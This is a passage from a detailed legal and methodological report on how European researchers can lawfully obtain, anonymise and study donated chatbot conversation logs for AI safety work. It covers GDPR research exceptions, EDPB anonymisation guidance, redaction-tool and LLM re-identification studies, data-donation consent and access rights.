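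White & Case's *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* says Denmark's rule applies to studies "of significant importance to society". Once researchers have used data under the rule, nobody may use it for anything except research or statistics, even if the person concerned consents. Aarhus University's guidance page *Scientific research purposes* tells staff that the Danish rules give them wide access to personal data when the purpose is exclusively scientific or statistical and they need the data for the research.

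France's provision is Article 44-6 of its Data Protection Act. A team in France would have to check its conditions separately, because meeting the German or Danish conditions doesn't show that the team meets the French ones.

Health data may also come under an EU-wide exception. Hogan Lovells' *EDPB Guidelines on processing personal data for scientific research* (2026) points out that researchers could combine legitimate interest with a provision of the European Health Data Space Regulation, an EU law on sharing electronic health data. The provision seems unlikely to cover the logs of a general-purpose chatbot, and it wouldn't help with data about religion or politics.

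### Projects in more than one country

Suppose the Berlin non-profit works with a Danish university and a team in California. The non-profit would have to show that its interests substantially outweigh those of the users. The university would rely on the Danish rule instead, which could limit what it shares. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Denmark*, the Danish data protection authority must approve in advance the disclosure of sensitive research data for use outside the GDPR's territory. Giving the California team remote access would probably count as disclosure too.

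A German university might not fall under section 27, because the German states have their own data protection laws. One of these laws, according to an unofficial translation published by the consultancy DATUREX, lets researchers pass data to recipients it doesn't cover if those recipients commit to using the data only for the named project.

The think tank CIPL complains of "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation" in its *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026). A joint project can deal with this most simply by keeping the conversations with one partner, running the analysis there and sending the others only aggregate results. The other partners may still be joint controllers if they helped to design the study, but fewer people would handle the conversations, and the project could avoid most of the problems with disclosure. If several partners have to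 read the conversations, they should apply the strictest of the national rules and record which law each partner relies on.

### Conversations about crimes

Research on misuse may also involve data about criminal convictions and offences, which Article 10 of the GDPR restricts. According to the EDPB draft, a private body needs explicit authorisation in law or a decision by a supervisory authority to use such data. Article 10 doesn't list consent as an alternative, so a confession in a donated chat history is a problem even if the donor is happy to share it.

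It isn't always clear which conversations contain data about an offence. If a user writes that he cheated three people out of their savings last month, the log very likely does. A request for a convincing fake email from a bank is more ambiguous, because it could come from someone who trains staff to spot fraud. A researcher who labels that user a fraudster may turn the request into an allegation about a person.

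The rules for using data about offences also vary by country. The Danish research rule covers this data as well as sensitive data, according to White & Case. Section 27 of the German act mentions only the sensitive data in Article 9, so the Berlin non-profit would need some other authorisation to use data about offences.

Researchers can reduce the problem by studying requests rather than people. They could have the company remove account identifiers, leave out confessions and label each message by the type of request, such as "requests a phishing email". They could still see the chatbot's answers and whether the user rephrased a request after a refusal, but they could no longer follow someone who spread a harmful task over several conversations. A private team that wants to study such users should ask a lawyer or the data protection authority before it obtains the logs.

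### People named in someone else's conversation

In the invented example from Lyon, Marta's brother Paul never used the chatbot or saw its privacy policy, so he has even less reason than she does to expect that researchers will read about his illness. The EDPB lets a controller assess many people's interests together when they clearly share those interests, but not when the controller has signs that their interests differ. A careful team would therefore do the balancing test separately for users and for the people they mention.

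In most studies the necessity test will help Paul more. Researchers may need to know that he has stopped taking lithium, but they don't need his name, the name of the bakery where he worked or his discharge letter. They should remove all three before anyone reads the conversation.

What remains may still be health data about Paul if someone who knows the family could recognise him. Marta's consent doesn't cover him, and her writing about his illness doesn't mean that he has made it public. So even in a donation study, the team would usually rely on legitimate interest or a public-interest task as the legal basis for his data, and would need a national research law to provide the exception for his health data. If no such law applies, the team has to remove the facts about his illness or make sure that nobody can trace them to him.

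## Whether conversations can be made anonymous

If the Berlin non-profit could get anonymous conversations about self-harm, the GDPR wouldn't apply to those conversations. The non-profit wouldn't need a legal basis or an exception for health data, and it could publish the files or send them to California. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to describe their data as anonymous, but that description will usually be wrong for full conversations.

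Even when anonymisation works, the people doing it are using personal data until they finish. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft of 7 July, they need a legal basis for anonymising the data, and an Article 9 exception if the data are sensitive. A team that downloads raw logs without these can't fix the problem by redacting the logs later that day.

### The same data can be anonymous for one organisation only

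The EU's Court of Justice dealt with coded data in *EDPS v SRB* (Case C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks for the EU, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them (datenschutz notizen, *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*). The consultancy Deloitte received the coded comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor found that the SRB had failed in its duty to inform their writers.

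On 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, according to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025). Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that coded data may or may not be personal data, depending on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same file can therefore be personal data for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that doesn't. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, the lower EU court.

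Suppose a chatbot company gives a university coded conversations and keeps the key. The conversations remain personal data for the company, but they could be anonymous for the university if it has no realistic way to identify anyone. That wouldn't excuse the company from telling users who receives their data, because the Court assessed this duty from the controller's position when the data is collected.

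Whether conversations count as anonymous for a university also depends on its role. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, which decides how to use them. The institute can assess from its own position whether the records are anonymous. In another, an agency analyses customer records on a retailer's instructions. If the retailer can identify the customers, the records are personal data for the agency as well. A university that designs its own study resembles the institute, while a contractor that labels conversations for the chatbot company resembles the agency.

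### The EDPB's test

The EDPB asks whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether anyone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying someone means being able to tell them apart from others and so treat them differently, even without learning their name. For the information to count as anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

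Researchers have to consider how much time and money identification would take, what technology exists and what other information people could find. They also have to consider who might get the data, including hackers and rogue employees as well as the intended recipients. A contract that forbids re-identification helps, but it doesn't count as a legal prohibition and can't replace technical protection. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people.

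The draft then sets three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person. Almost any long conversation fails this, because nobody else has written the same things.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person. A conversation about someone's career may fail because the same career is on LinkedIn.
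- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to work out something about a particular person that could affect them and that they couldn't have learned from general knowledge.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. If the data fail one, the researchers have to examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person. They can start with a simplified assessment, which ignores differences between the organisations and people who might try. If they find a problem, they can move to a contextual assessment, in which they consider what each organisation or person could realistically do.

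A dataset is anonymous only if everyone in it is protected from being identified. If 990 conversations are anonymous and ten aren't, the GDPR applies to the whole set unless the researchers handle the ten separately. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* describes this as an assessment of each record on its own merits, which could lead researchers to think that a few identifiable records matter less than they do.

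According to the draft, re-identification is more likely to succeed when the data contain many precise details about each person. This rule of thumb also fits conversations, though most of the draft's worked examples involve tables, statistics or tracking data rather than free text. A chat history that covers two years of someone's work, health and family contains a great many precise details about that person.

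### How researchers remove identifying details

Research teams combine several methods, roughly in this order. Marta's invented log about her brother Paul shows what each one does.

1. **Remove the metadata.** The team deletes Marta's name, email address and account number and gives her a random code. It can replace "14 October, 02:14" with "day 12, night".
2. **Find names and numbers in the text.** Named-entity recognition is software that marks the names of people, places and organisations. Pattern-matching rules find phone numbers and email addresses. Together they should catch "Paul" and the name of the bakery.
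3. **Replace what they find.** "Paul" becomes a label such as PERSON 1, or an invented name. Using the same label throughout lets readers follow who is who.
4. **Rewrite the indirect clues.** Some teams ask a language model to make revealing phrases vaguer, so that "his job at the bakery" becomes "his job".
5. **Have people check the result.** Software can't always judge whether a name identifies the speaker. In a test that Wen and Li built, reviewers removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there.
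6. **Publish totals instead of text.** The team reports how often the chatbot gave bad advice about stopping medication, and keeps the conversations.

After the third step, a friend of the family might still recognise Paul from his lost job and his lithium.

Totals can also reveal information about individuals. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the combined pay of its six engineers, while an internal report gives the combined pay of five of them. Anyone with both figures can calculate what the sixth earns. Researchers who publish several tables from the same logs need to check for this, especially when a table covers only a few people.

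### What the tools miss

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 redaction tools on artificial chatbot conversations, medical appointments and meetings. The researchers based the people in these texts on US census records so they could calculate how many Americans shared a given set of facts. They then used a language model to try to recover the facts from the redacted text. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other facts to give a better than one-in-five chance of picking out the right person.

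| Tool | Details written plainly | Details written in unusual ways | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's widely used free tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Average of all tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

People write to chatbots informally, so the column for unusual forms is probably closer to real use than the column for plain text. Azure did best partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. The team deliberately chose people whom a few facts would single out, so the rates don't describe the average user, but these are the people who can stop a whole dataset from being anonymous.

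A redaction tool's performance can also depend on the language. In a smaller comparison of plainly written details, Presidio's failure rate rose from 48% in English to 88% in Spanish, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Malaysian names, addresses and identity numbers, and included Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download from OpenAI. After Privacy Filter had redacted texts in Malaysian English, attackers re-identified 18% of people when the details were written plainly and 59% when they took unusual forms. On texts in Malay, Presidio destroyed most of the original wording and still left 40% of people identifiable. A European team should therefore test its tool on the languages in its own logs before relying on it.

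### Attackers who can search the web

A model can recover facts about a speaker from a redacted transcript alone. If it can also search the web, it may find the speaker's name. The best evidence comes from interviews that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, released in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals about their work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts.

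*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported the first re-identifications in January, of 6 of the 24 scientists Li tried to identify. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues then identified 9 of 33, as far as they could tell from checking the matches by hand (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). They also tested their method on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing the links and names that revealed who those users were. It correctly identified 67% of them, for $1 to $4 per person.

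Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. To measure success rates properly, they wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They then tested several defences on 143 of these that at least one model had solved.

After Presidio masked the names, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the 143 interviews, and the models' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Refusals by commercial chatbots wouldn't protect a published dataset, because two of the five most successful setups used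 models that anyone can download.

These results probably overstate the danger for most chatbot users, because scientists publish papers about their projects and the people behind the artificial interviews had all described themselves online. Marta may have no public profile. But web searches don't test whether a neighbour or colleague would recognise her, and a long chat history reveals much more than one interview. The 3.4% also matters legally, because if 43 people in a dataset can be identified for a few dollars each, the chance of identification is more than insignificant for at least some of the people in it.

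The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification even cheaper. If the risk of re-identification becomes significant, anonymous data become personal data again. Researchers should therefore reassess their data from time to time, but they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded.

### Health details in real ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, show what can remain in real logs after automated redaction. They analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software had already removed account details and replaced names, places and phone numbers with labels. They then used a language model to check the users' messages for health information and give each conversation a privacy risk score from 1 to 5.

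It found personal health information in 21.3% of conversations and rated 3.6% as high or extreme risk. About one in twelve of the health conversations named a hospital or doctor, and a similar share revealed a stigmatised condition, such as a mental illness or HIV. The model also labelled 632 conversations as containing direct clinical identifiers, such as medical record numbers or full names linked to an illness. Redaction should have removed many of these. Some may be false alarms, but two human reviewers agreed with the model's labels in 94% of the 200 cases they checked.

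Zaman and Hoque didn't try to identify anyone, and their scale gives the top score to any stigmatised condition, even if the conversation contains no clue to who the user is. The 3.6% is therefore not an estimate of how many conversations someone could trace to a person. Their study is better evidence of how sensitive the logs are and of what redaction leaves behind.

They also examined 7,051 of ChatGPT's memory notes. Health information appeared in 41.1% of the notes, about twice the share in conversations, though the share rated high or extreme risk was the same for both. A note can combine someone's age, occupation and diagnosis in one sentence, so an attacker doesn't have to collect them from dozens of chats. A team that isn't studying memory itself should delete these notes first. The notes may become less common in donated files, because OpenAI has changed the memory feature, and Zaman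 and Hoque no longer found them in ChatGPT's data export in September 2026.

### What redaction costs safety research

Suppose Ana drives the school bus in a mountain village. At one in the morning she writes to a chatbot that her sleeping tablet hasn't worked, that she starts work at six, and that her husband is away, so she is alone with their baby. She asks whether she can take another. The chatbot replies that two tablets are within the daily limit and wishes her a good night.

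This answer is dangerous because Ana could still be drowsy when she drives children down a mountain road, and she might not hear the baby. But a careful redactor would remove the village, the job and the family, since a village probably has only one school-bus driver with a baby. The redacted conversation would show only a person with insomnia asking about a dose and getting an answer that looks merely incomplete. A researcher who graded it would probably miss the failure.

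Vaguer wording can preserve some of the details needed to judge safety. For example, "The user drives for work early in the morning and is caring for a baby alone" conveys most of the danger and could describe many people. But someone has to read the original conversation to know which details matter, so the team should grade the chatbot's replies in a secure environment before preparing a version for release.

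Heavier automatic rewriting can make text hard for people to read. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found this problem with the method that gave the strongest protection, which randomly replaces individual words. Hard-to-read text would be useless for judging whether a chatbot had answered a suicidal user with enough care.

Another option is to break up each user's history, so that nobody can tell which conversations belong to the same person. This greatly reduces what an attacker can learn about anyone. It works for a study of how often chatbots refuse dangerous requests, but researchers could not use it to study a delusion that develops over three months.

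### What to release and what to keep secure

The evidence supports a fairly cautious division:

| Material | Where it belongs | Main condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for large groups | Open release | The team has checked that nobody can combine tables to single out a person |
| Labels without text, such as "user mentions self-harm, chatbot gives no crisis line" | Usually open release | No dates, user codes or rare combinations |
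| Short extracts with vaguer details | Open release only after human checks and an attempted re-identification | Otherwise a secure environment |
| Full conversations | Secure environment | Ordinary phrases can identify people after the names are gone |
| Linked histories, memory notes and uploaded files | Secure environment with the strictest access | They combine many facts about the same person |

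A team that tests its extracts by trying to re-identify people can reveal private details to a search company through its queries. It should therefore start with a model on its own computers, as Zaman and Hoque did for their analysis, and search the web only for a small sample.

It is less clear whether data in a secure environment can be anonymous for the researchers who use them. The EDPB describes a research institute that holds a table of patient data, prevents its staff from copying it and has no record of who is in it. The institute considers possible leaks and hacking, and concludes that nobody likely to see the table would know that a particular person was included. Researchers could try a similar argument for short chatbot extracts, but it would be much weaker for full conversations, because the text may reveal who wrote it.

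Lawyers disagree about how widely such arguments apply. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* summarises a discussion among 115 participants in December 2025. Some thought that coded data would be anonymous for a recipient only in extremely rare cases. Participants also disagreed about whether a contract can do much to prevent re-identification, whether to consider illegal attacks, and whether singling someone out is the same as identifying them. The EDPB has since taken a position on contracts and illegal attacks in a draft, on which public comments were due by 30 October 2026.

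The privacy group noyb reads *EDPS v SRB* narrowly and sees "very little room" to exempt coded data from the GDPR. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, published in the newsletter digidata, reports this view and rejects it, arguing that if organisations can hardly ever treat data as anonymous, they have less reason to anonymise it and may keep richer personal data. That worry is reasonable for patient tables and survey answers. The dispute matters less for full chatbot conversations, because a recipient who can identify some users for a few dollars each holds personal data on either view.

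## How users can obtain and donate their own conversations

Researchers can rarely make full conversations anonymous, but they can ask the people who wrote them for permission. In a data donation study, users get their records from a company and give them to researchers. The company doesn't have to approve the study or even know about it, because the users are exercising their own rights under the GDPR.

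### Access and portability

Article 15, the right of access, lets people ask a company for a copy of their personal data and for information about how the company uses it. Article 20, the right to data portability, lets people take data they gave to one service and reuse it elsewhere. Under either article, the company normally has a month to respond and can't charge a fee.

| | Access (Article 15) | Portability (Article 20) |
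|---|---|---|
| Data covered | All personal data that the company holds about the user, including its own inferences | Data that the user provided, if the company processes them automatically on the basis of consent or a contract |
| Format | A commonly used electronic format, if the user asked electronically | A structured, commonly used format that software can read |
| Explanations | Purposes, recipients, storage period and similar details | None |
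| Direct transfer to a researcher | No | Yes, where technically feasible |

In the invented example from Lyon, the messages that Marta wrote about her brother Paul fall under both rights. The legal status of the chatbot's replies is less certain. She has a strong claim to them under Article 15, because advice on how to talk to her brother relates to her. Hase, Ausloos and colleagues (2024), in *Fulfilling data access obligations*, add that companies may have to supply whatever users need to understand their data, and Marta's messages make little sense without the replies. OpenAI could argue that Article 20 doesn't cover the replies because she provided only her own messages. Safety researchers need the replies, so a donor who must request the data in writing should rely on Article 15 and also cite Article 20 to get a usable file.

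A university could in theory ask donors to have their histories sent to it directly under Article 20. But the donors could not check the file first, so it is usually better for them to download it themselves.

### One donation from start to finish

de Schipper, a research engineer at the University of Amsterdam, describes how students at Utrecht University donated their ChatGPT histories with Port, a free-standing web application for data donation. Suppose that Marta joins a study that uses the same software.

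1. **She requests her data.** She clicks the export button in ChatGPT's settings, and OpenAI emails her a link, usually within minutes.
2. **She downloads the archive.** Her conversations are in JSON, a format that suits computer programs but is hard for most people to read.
3. **Port filters the archive on her own computer.** The software runs entirely in her browser. It extracts the conversations and leaves out the rest, such as her profile and the photo of Paul's discharge letter.
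4. **She checks the result.** Port shows the conversations in a searchable table, so she can look up "Paul" and see what she would be sharing about him. The study should let her remove anything she wants to keep private.
5. **She consents.** She clicks a button marked "Yes, share for research".
6. **Port sends the file.** The researchers receive nothing until this point.

The Utrecht students needed between 30 minutes and an hour, with a research assistant's help. That isn't long enough to read a whole chat history. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged about 2,750 exchanges each, and many had presumably forgotten most of what they wrote. A donation tool could help by flagging conversations that mention names or health.

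Letting donors remove conversations makes their consent more meaningful but can distort a safety study, because people may remove the conversations that went worst. The software could record how many conversations each donor removed, and from which months, without keeping the text, so that researchers would at least know how much was missing.

### What the export files leave out

ChatGPT's export includes the messages, replies, times and model names that safety researchers need most. But the files that Karnam and colleagues list don't include safety records, such as whether an automatic filter flagged a message. If OpenAI keeps such records about a user, Article 15 should cover them. Hase and colleagues stress that a company can't use a download button to limit what people are entitled to receive. A donor could therefore ask OpenAI for the records, though the company might withhold some details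 to protect trade secrets. Researchers could learn a lot from even a few successful requests by comparing what the filters flagged with what the chatbot did next.

Anthropic also lets Claude users export their conversations, and Google lets Gemini users export theirs through Takeout, its general export service. Each company organises its files differently, so a filter written for ChatGPT won't work on the others. Before recruiting anyone, a team should hold test conversations on each service, upload a file, delete one conversation and check what the export contains.

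Users outside the EU seem to get much the same export files from ChatGPT as EU users. Half of Karnam and colleagues' donors lived in the United States, and other teams have collected exports in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. If OpenAI stops offering exports, a user in France can complain to a data protection authority, but users outside the EU depend on local law, such as the California Consumer Privacy Act, or on OpenAI's willingness to provide the data.

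### Consent that meets the GDPR's standard

A long chat history almost always contains special-category data, so donors must give explicit consent, and clicking "upload" isn't enough. Donors should see a statement that their history may reveal things like their health, sex life or religion, and expressly agree that the researchers may use this information for the study.

The form should also list who else will see the conversations. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the conversations they collected, and pointed out that it belongs to the same family of OpenAI models that the donors had used. Even so, donors may not expect a university to send their messages back to OpenAI for analysis.

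#### Payment and pressure

Consent must be freely given. According to the EDPB, paying people for income they lose by taking part normally causes no problem, but a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income might. Karnam and colleagues offered $5 for conversations, $3 for uploaded and generated files, and up to $4 for a survey and two smaller files. The maximum of $12 is unlikely to pressure anyone much. But paying for each type of file, unlike a flat fee, gives people a reason to hand over photos and documents they would otherwise keep, and these often concern someone else.

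The Utrecht students received a €15 gift card, but they had reason to hesitate because their histories could reveal cheating. The university signed a promise never to make the researchers hand over the data for fraud or plagiarism cases. Any team that recruits people through an employer, school or clinic should get a similar promise from that institution.

#### One study or a whole field

Researchers often don't know at the start what else they'll want to study. The EDPB allows them to ask donors for broad consent, which covers future projects in a certain area of research. The area must be clear enough for donors to understand what they are agreeing to. The EDPB's examples include medical research in oncology and sociological research in criminology. "Scientific research" alone is too vague. "AI safety" might be too vague as well, since it could cover both suicide prevention and cyberattacks.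 "How chatbots respond to people in distress" would be safer.

Researchers who use broad consent have to make up for the lack of detail. They should publish information about each new project and let donors subscribe to updates. They should also consider other safeguards such as a time limit on the consent or an oversight body that includes a donor representative. In one EDPB example, a network of hospitals collects patients' data for five years, then asks for their consent again before adding new data.

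The alternative is dynamic consent, in which researchers ask donors again for each new project or stage. This gives donors more control, but some will have changed their email address or won't reply. A team could combine the two by relying on broad consent for work on distress and asking again before using the histories for anything else.

#### Withdrawing a donation

Donors can withdraw their consent at any time, and researchers normally then have to delete their data, but a consent form that meets American ethics standards may not allow for that deletion.

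Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of undergraduates at a US university. The team told students in the consent form that they had a right to withdraw at any time, but that it couldn't delete their histories on request after the donation because it would keep no link between donors and files. It stored email addresses separately and, after paying the students, replaced each address with a one-way hash, a code from which the address is hard to recover.

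The university's review board approved the study, and the GDPR almost certainly didn't apply to it. One advantage of the design is that anyone who broke into the research server would find no list of donors. But under the GDPR, a right to withdraw would be worth very little if the researchers could keep using the history.

Article 11 of the GDPR might excuse a European team from some requests, including requests for erasure, if it can't identify the person, unless the person supplies enough information to find their data. A student who still had her export could send the team the text and time of one message. Ammari and colleagues' dataset contains both, as well as a user ID that connects each student's sessions, so the researchers could use one message to find her whole history.

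Donors can withdraw without telling the researchers who they are. After the upload, the donation tool can show each donor a random code, which the researchers store with the chat history in place of a name. A donor who wants to withdraw sends the researchers that code.

The consent form allowed for future research with de-identified data and for sharing in aggregated form, but Ammari and colleagues now plan to release the de-identified dataset itself, after more checks. A European team that wanted to do this would have to tell donors about the release in the original form or go back and ask them.

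### Minors, people in crisis and people who never consented

The EDPB lists pupils among the people whose consent can be unreliable because of an imbalance of power, and tells researchers not to use consent as the legal basis if they have doubts. Ammari and colleagues accepted only adults, and the youngest age group in Karnam and colleagues' study was 18 to 24. Including only adults makes a study much simpler but leaves out teenagers, whose safety is one of the main reasons to study chatbots.

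National rules differ on when a minor can agree to take part in research. If a parent has to give permission, the researchers shouldn't show the parent the conversations. A teenager may have told a chatbot about self-harm because she couldn't tell her parents, and a badly designed donation tool could reveal it to them.

An adult with a mental illness can usually consent. The EDPB says that being a patient doesn't in itself prevent someone from consenting freely, but that researchers shouldn't rely on consent if an illness severely affects the person's capacity to give it. In one of its examples, an institute studying people with a neurological disease first consults a patients' organisation, then excludes those who can't consent freely. A team studying delusions could ask clinicians or a support group for similar advice. It could also wait until donors have recovered and ask them to confirm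 their decision a few weeks later.

Someone who is still deluded may consent because they see no problem with the conversations. Excluding such people protects them, but the study will then mostly describe people who recovered. Relatives can't donate a person's chat history on their own authority, though some national laws let a family member or guardian consent to medical research for someone who has lost capacity.

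Even when a user donates a conversation, researchers need a separate legal basis and exception to use data about people like Paul. Software can reduce this problem by removing names and uploaded files before anything leaves the donor's computer.

### How well companies answer requests

Hase and colleagues collected the experiences of researchers from 12 donation projects that ran between 2018 and 2024. The projects used data from services such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and WhatsApp. The researchers identified 14 problems and attributed most of them to companies' failure to follow the law.

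| What the law requires | Problems that researchers met |
|---|---|
| Data that are easy to get and use | Users could request data only in the browser or only in the app; confusing menus and login checks; no way to limit the request; different file formats; repeated requests; no notice when the file was ready; download links that expired |
| Clear information about the data | No information on whether the file was complete, how the company had organised it, what its measurements meant or what had changed since earlier exports |
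| Complete data | Missing activities, missing content and missing context |

In all 12 projects, researchers had no information on whether the files were complete. Awkward procedures also affect who takes part in a study. On Twitter, now X, users could face a password check, a second login step and a request for a copy of their ID. People who give up at that stage probably differ from those who persist, so a study may lose its less confident users before it collects any data.

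ChatGPT's export avoids several of these problems because it is quick and comes in a format that software can read. But changes in the files can still mislead researchers. For example, memory notes disappeared from the export during 2026, so a team comparing donations from different years could easily mistake a change in the export for a change in what ChatGPT remembered.

In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) tested seven major services, with two long-used accounts on each. None met every requirement. Microsoft did worst. Its login codes never arrived, only one of the two requests produced a response, and that response lacked basic account data. Amazon supplied 15,906 files in one case, but its 2023 export included 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, so Pöhn and Gruschka concluded that its earlier response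 had been incomplete.

Two accounts per service are too few to measure how often requests fail, and neither team tested a chatbot. Their results still give anyone who plans to collect histories from Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot reason to be careful, because a large archive can look complete when it isn't. Researchers can also use test accounts to check for gaps, because they know exactly what they typed.

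### Could a company refuse because the data are for research?

At present, users don't have to explain why they want their data. Hase and colleagues cite Case C-307/22, in which a patient wanted his dental records to bring a claim against his dentist. The EU's Court of Justice held that he could have a copy even though his reason had nothing to do with data protection.

The Court has since allowed companies to refuse some abusive requests. In *Brillen Rottler* (Case C-526/24, decided on 19 March 2026), a man living in Austria signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for his data less than two weeks later, according to datenschutz notizen. The company refused, arguing that he did this regularly to claim damages. The Court held that a company can refuse a request made solely to obtain compensation for an alleged GDPR breach, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies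 concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*.

A company can refuse even someone's first request, but it has to prove abusive intent. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU*, a law firm's note on the case, describes this burden of proof as high. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* points out that, under the same judgment, a company that wrongly refuses can face a claim for damages based on the breach of the right of access itself.

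The judgment shouldn't harm donation studies much. Donors have normally used the chatbot for months for their own reasons, and they aren't trying to provoke a breach. A company might argue that donors only want the researchers' payment, but a small fee for an hour's work is very different from a series of damages claims. Researchers can weaken the argument further by telling donors that the export also lets them see what the company holds about them.

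The Digital Omnibus is a more serious threat. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the European Commission proposed letting people use the right of access only for data protection purposes. On a literal reading, that would exclude someone who requests her chat history so that a university can study how a chatbot answers suicidal users.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to earlier cases. In one case, six Uber drivers had asked for data about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated their work, and an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose much of it in 2023. Under the proposal, Uber could have replied that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment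 dispute. Ponce Del Castillo objects that someone "may be right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it". The same could happen to a user who suspects that a chatbot made her illness worse.

The Commission presents the Omnibus as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Companies have a fair complaint about requests sent only to provoke a lawsuit, but they can already refuse those under *Brillen Rottler*, so the case for a wider limit is weak.

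The limit would probably affect written requests more than export buttons. Users don't have to give a reason to use an export button, and a company that removed it would annoy many customers who have nothing to do with research. A company could much more easily refuse written requests for data that the export leaves out, such as safety flags. It might also block requests from people it knew to be taking part in an unwelcome study. Donors could use the right to portability instead, since the proposed limit concerns the right of access, but they might then get only their own messages.

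The member states appear to have kept some version of the limit on access requests. In March 2026, EDRi listed the main GDPR changes that an early compromise in the Council of the EU had dropped, and the limit wasn't among them. EDRi's later commentary still listed "the exercise of data subject rights" as an area of concern. The Council settled its position on 21 October, and Parliament was still discussing the proposal in November. Until a final text takes effect, users can request their conversations for a study without giving a reason. A team that depends on donations would do well to collect them before then, and to have donors save the full archive in case they later want to share more of it.

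## What studies of donated conversations have found

Several thousand people have donated their chatbot histories to research. Most teams found donors through companies that pay people for small online tasks. These collections show how ordinary users talk to chatbots over months or years, but the teams rarely checked whether the replies were safe. Other researchers looked for people who had formed a close relationship with a chatbot or had come to harm. Their studies are much smaller, but they provide most of the evidence on safety.

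### Ordinary use over several years

Karnam and colleagues built the InVivoGPT collection between July 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 300 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant needed at least 100 ChatGPT conversations and 90 days of activity. The donated histories contain 138,231 conversations and go back to December 2022, so the team could follow changes over three years.

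Donors gradually brought more personal matters to ChatGPT. The share of conversations about health was 33% higher with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and the share about mental health was 19% higher, while the share about programming fell by about half. The proportion of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

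The last pair of figures probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4o labelled the chatbot's role in each exchange as assistant, advisor or companion, and it was wrong in 28% of the exchanges that people checked. The more someone writes in a month, the more likely at least one exchange is to be labelled companion by mistake. The average share of a donor's exchanges with that label is a better guide, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%.

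ChatGPT also began to guide conversations more. The share of conversations in which the donor took up at least one of its suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Karnam and colleagues worry that this could reduce users' autonomy, but they also count it as steering when a user simply answers ChatGPT's question. This would include a user telling ChatGPT how many tablets she has taken after it asks, although a careful pharmacist would ask the same thing.

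Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of the conversations, or more than 7,000. The team set out to measure how use was changing, but grading ChatGPT's replies in these conversations would be a valuable safety study.

Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT's memory notes in the histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors. About half of the notes (52%) recorded something about the user's mind, such as a fear of failure in major career decisions. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Even so, 35% of the donors had health information in their notes.

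Zaman and Hoque studied a larger collection from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In February 2026, 1,252 people recruited through Clickworker, another paid-task website, donated 202,590 ChatGPT conversations. After dropping very short histories, they analysed 1,057 users and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of its memory notes without an explicit request. This usefully replicates the 96% that Dash and colleagues found in a mostly European and American group, although both teams identified requests by looking for phrases such as "remember this" and could have missed less direct ones.

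### Other chatbots and a commercial panel

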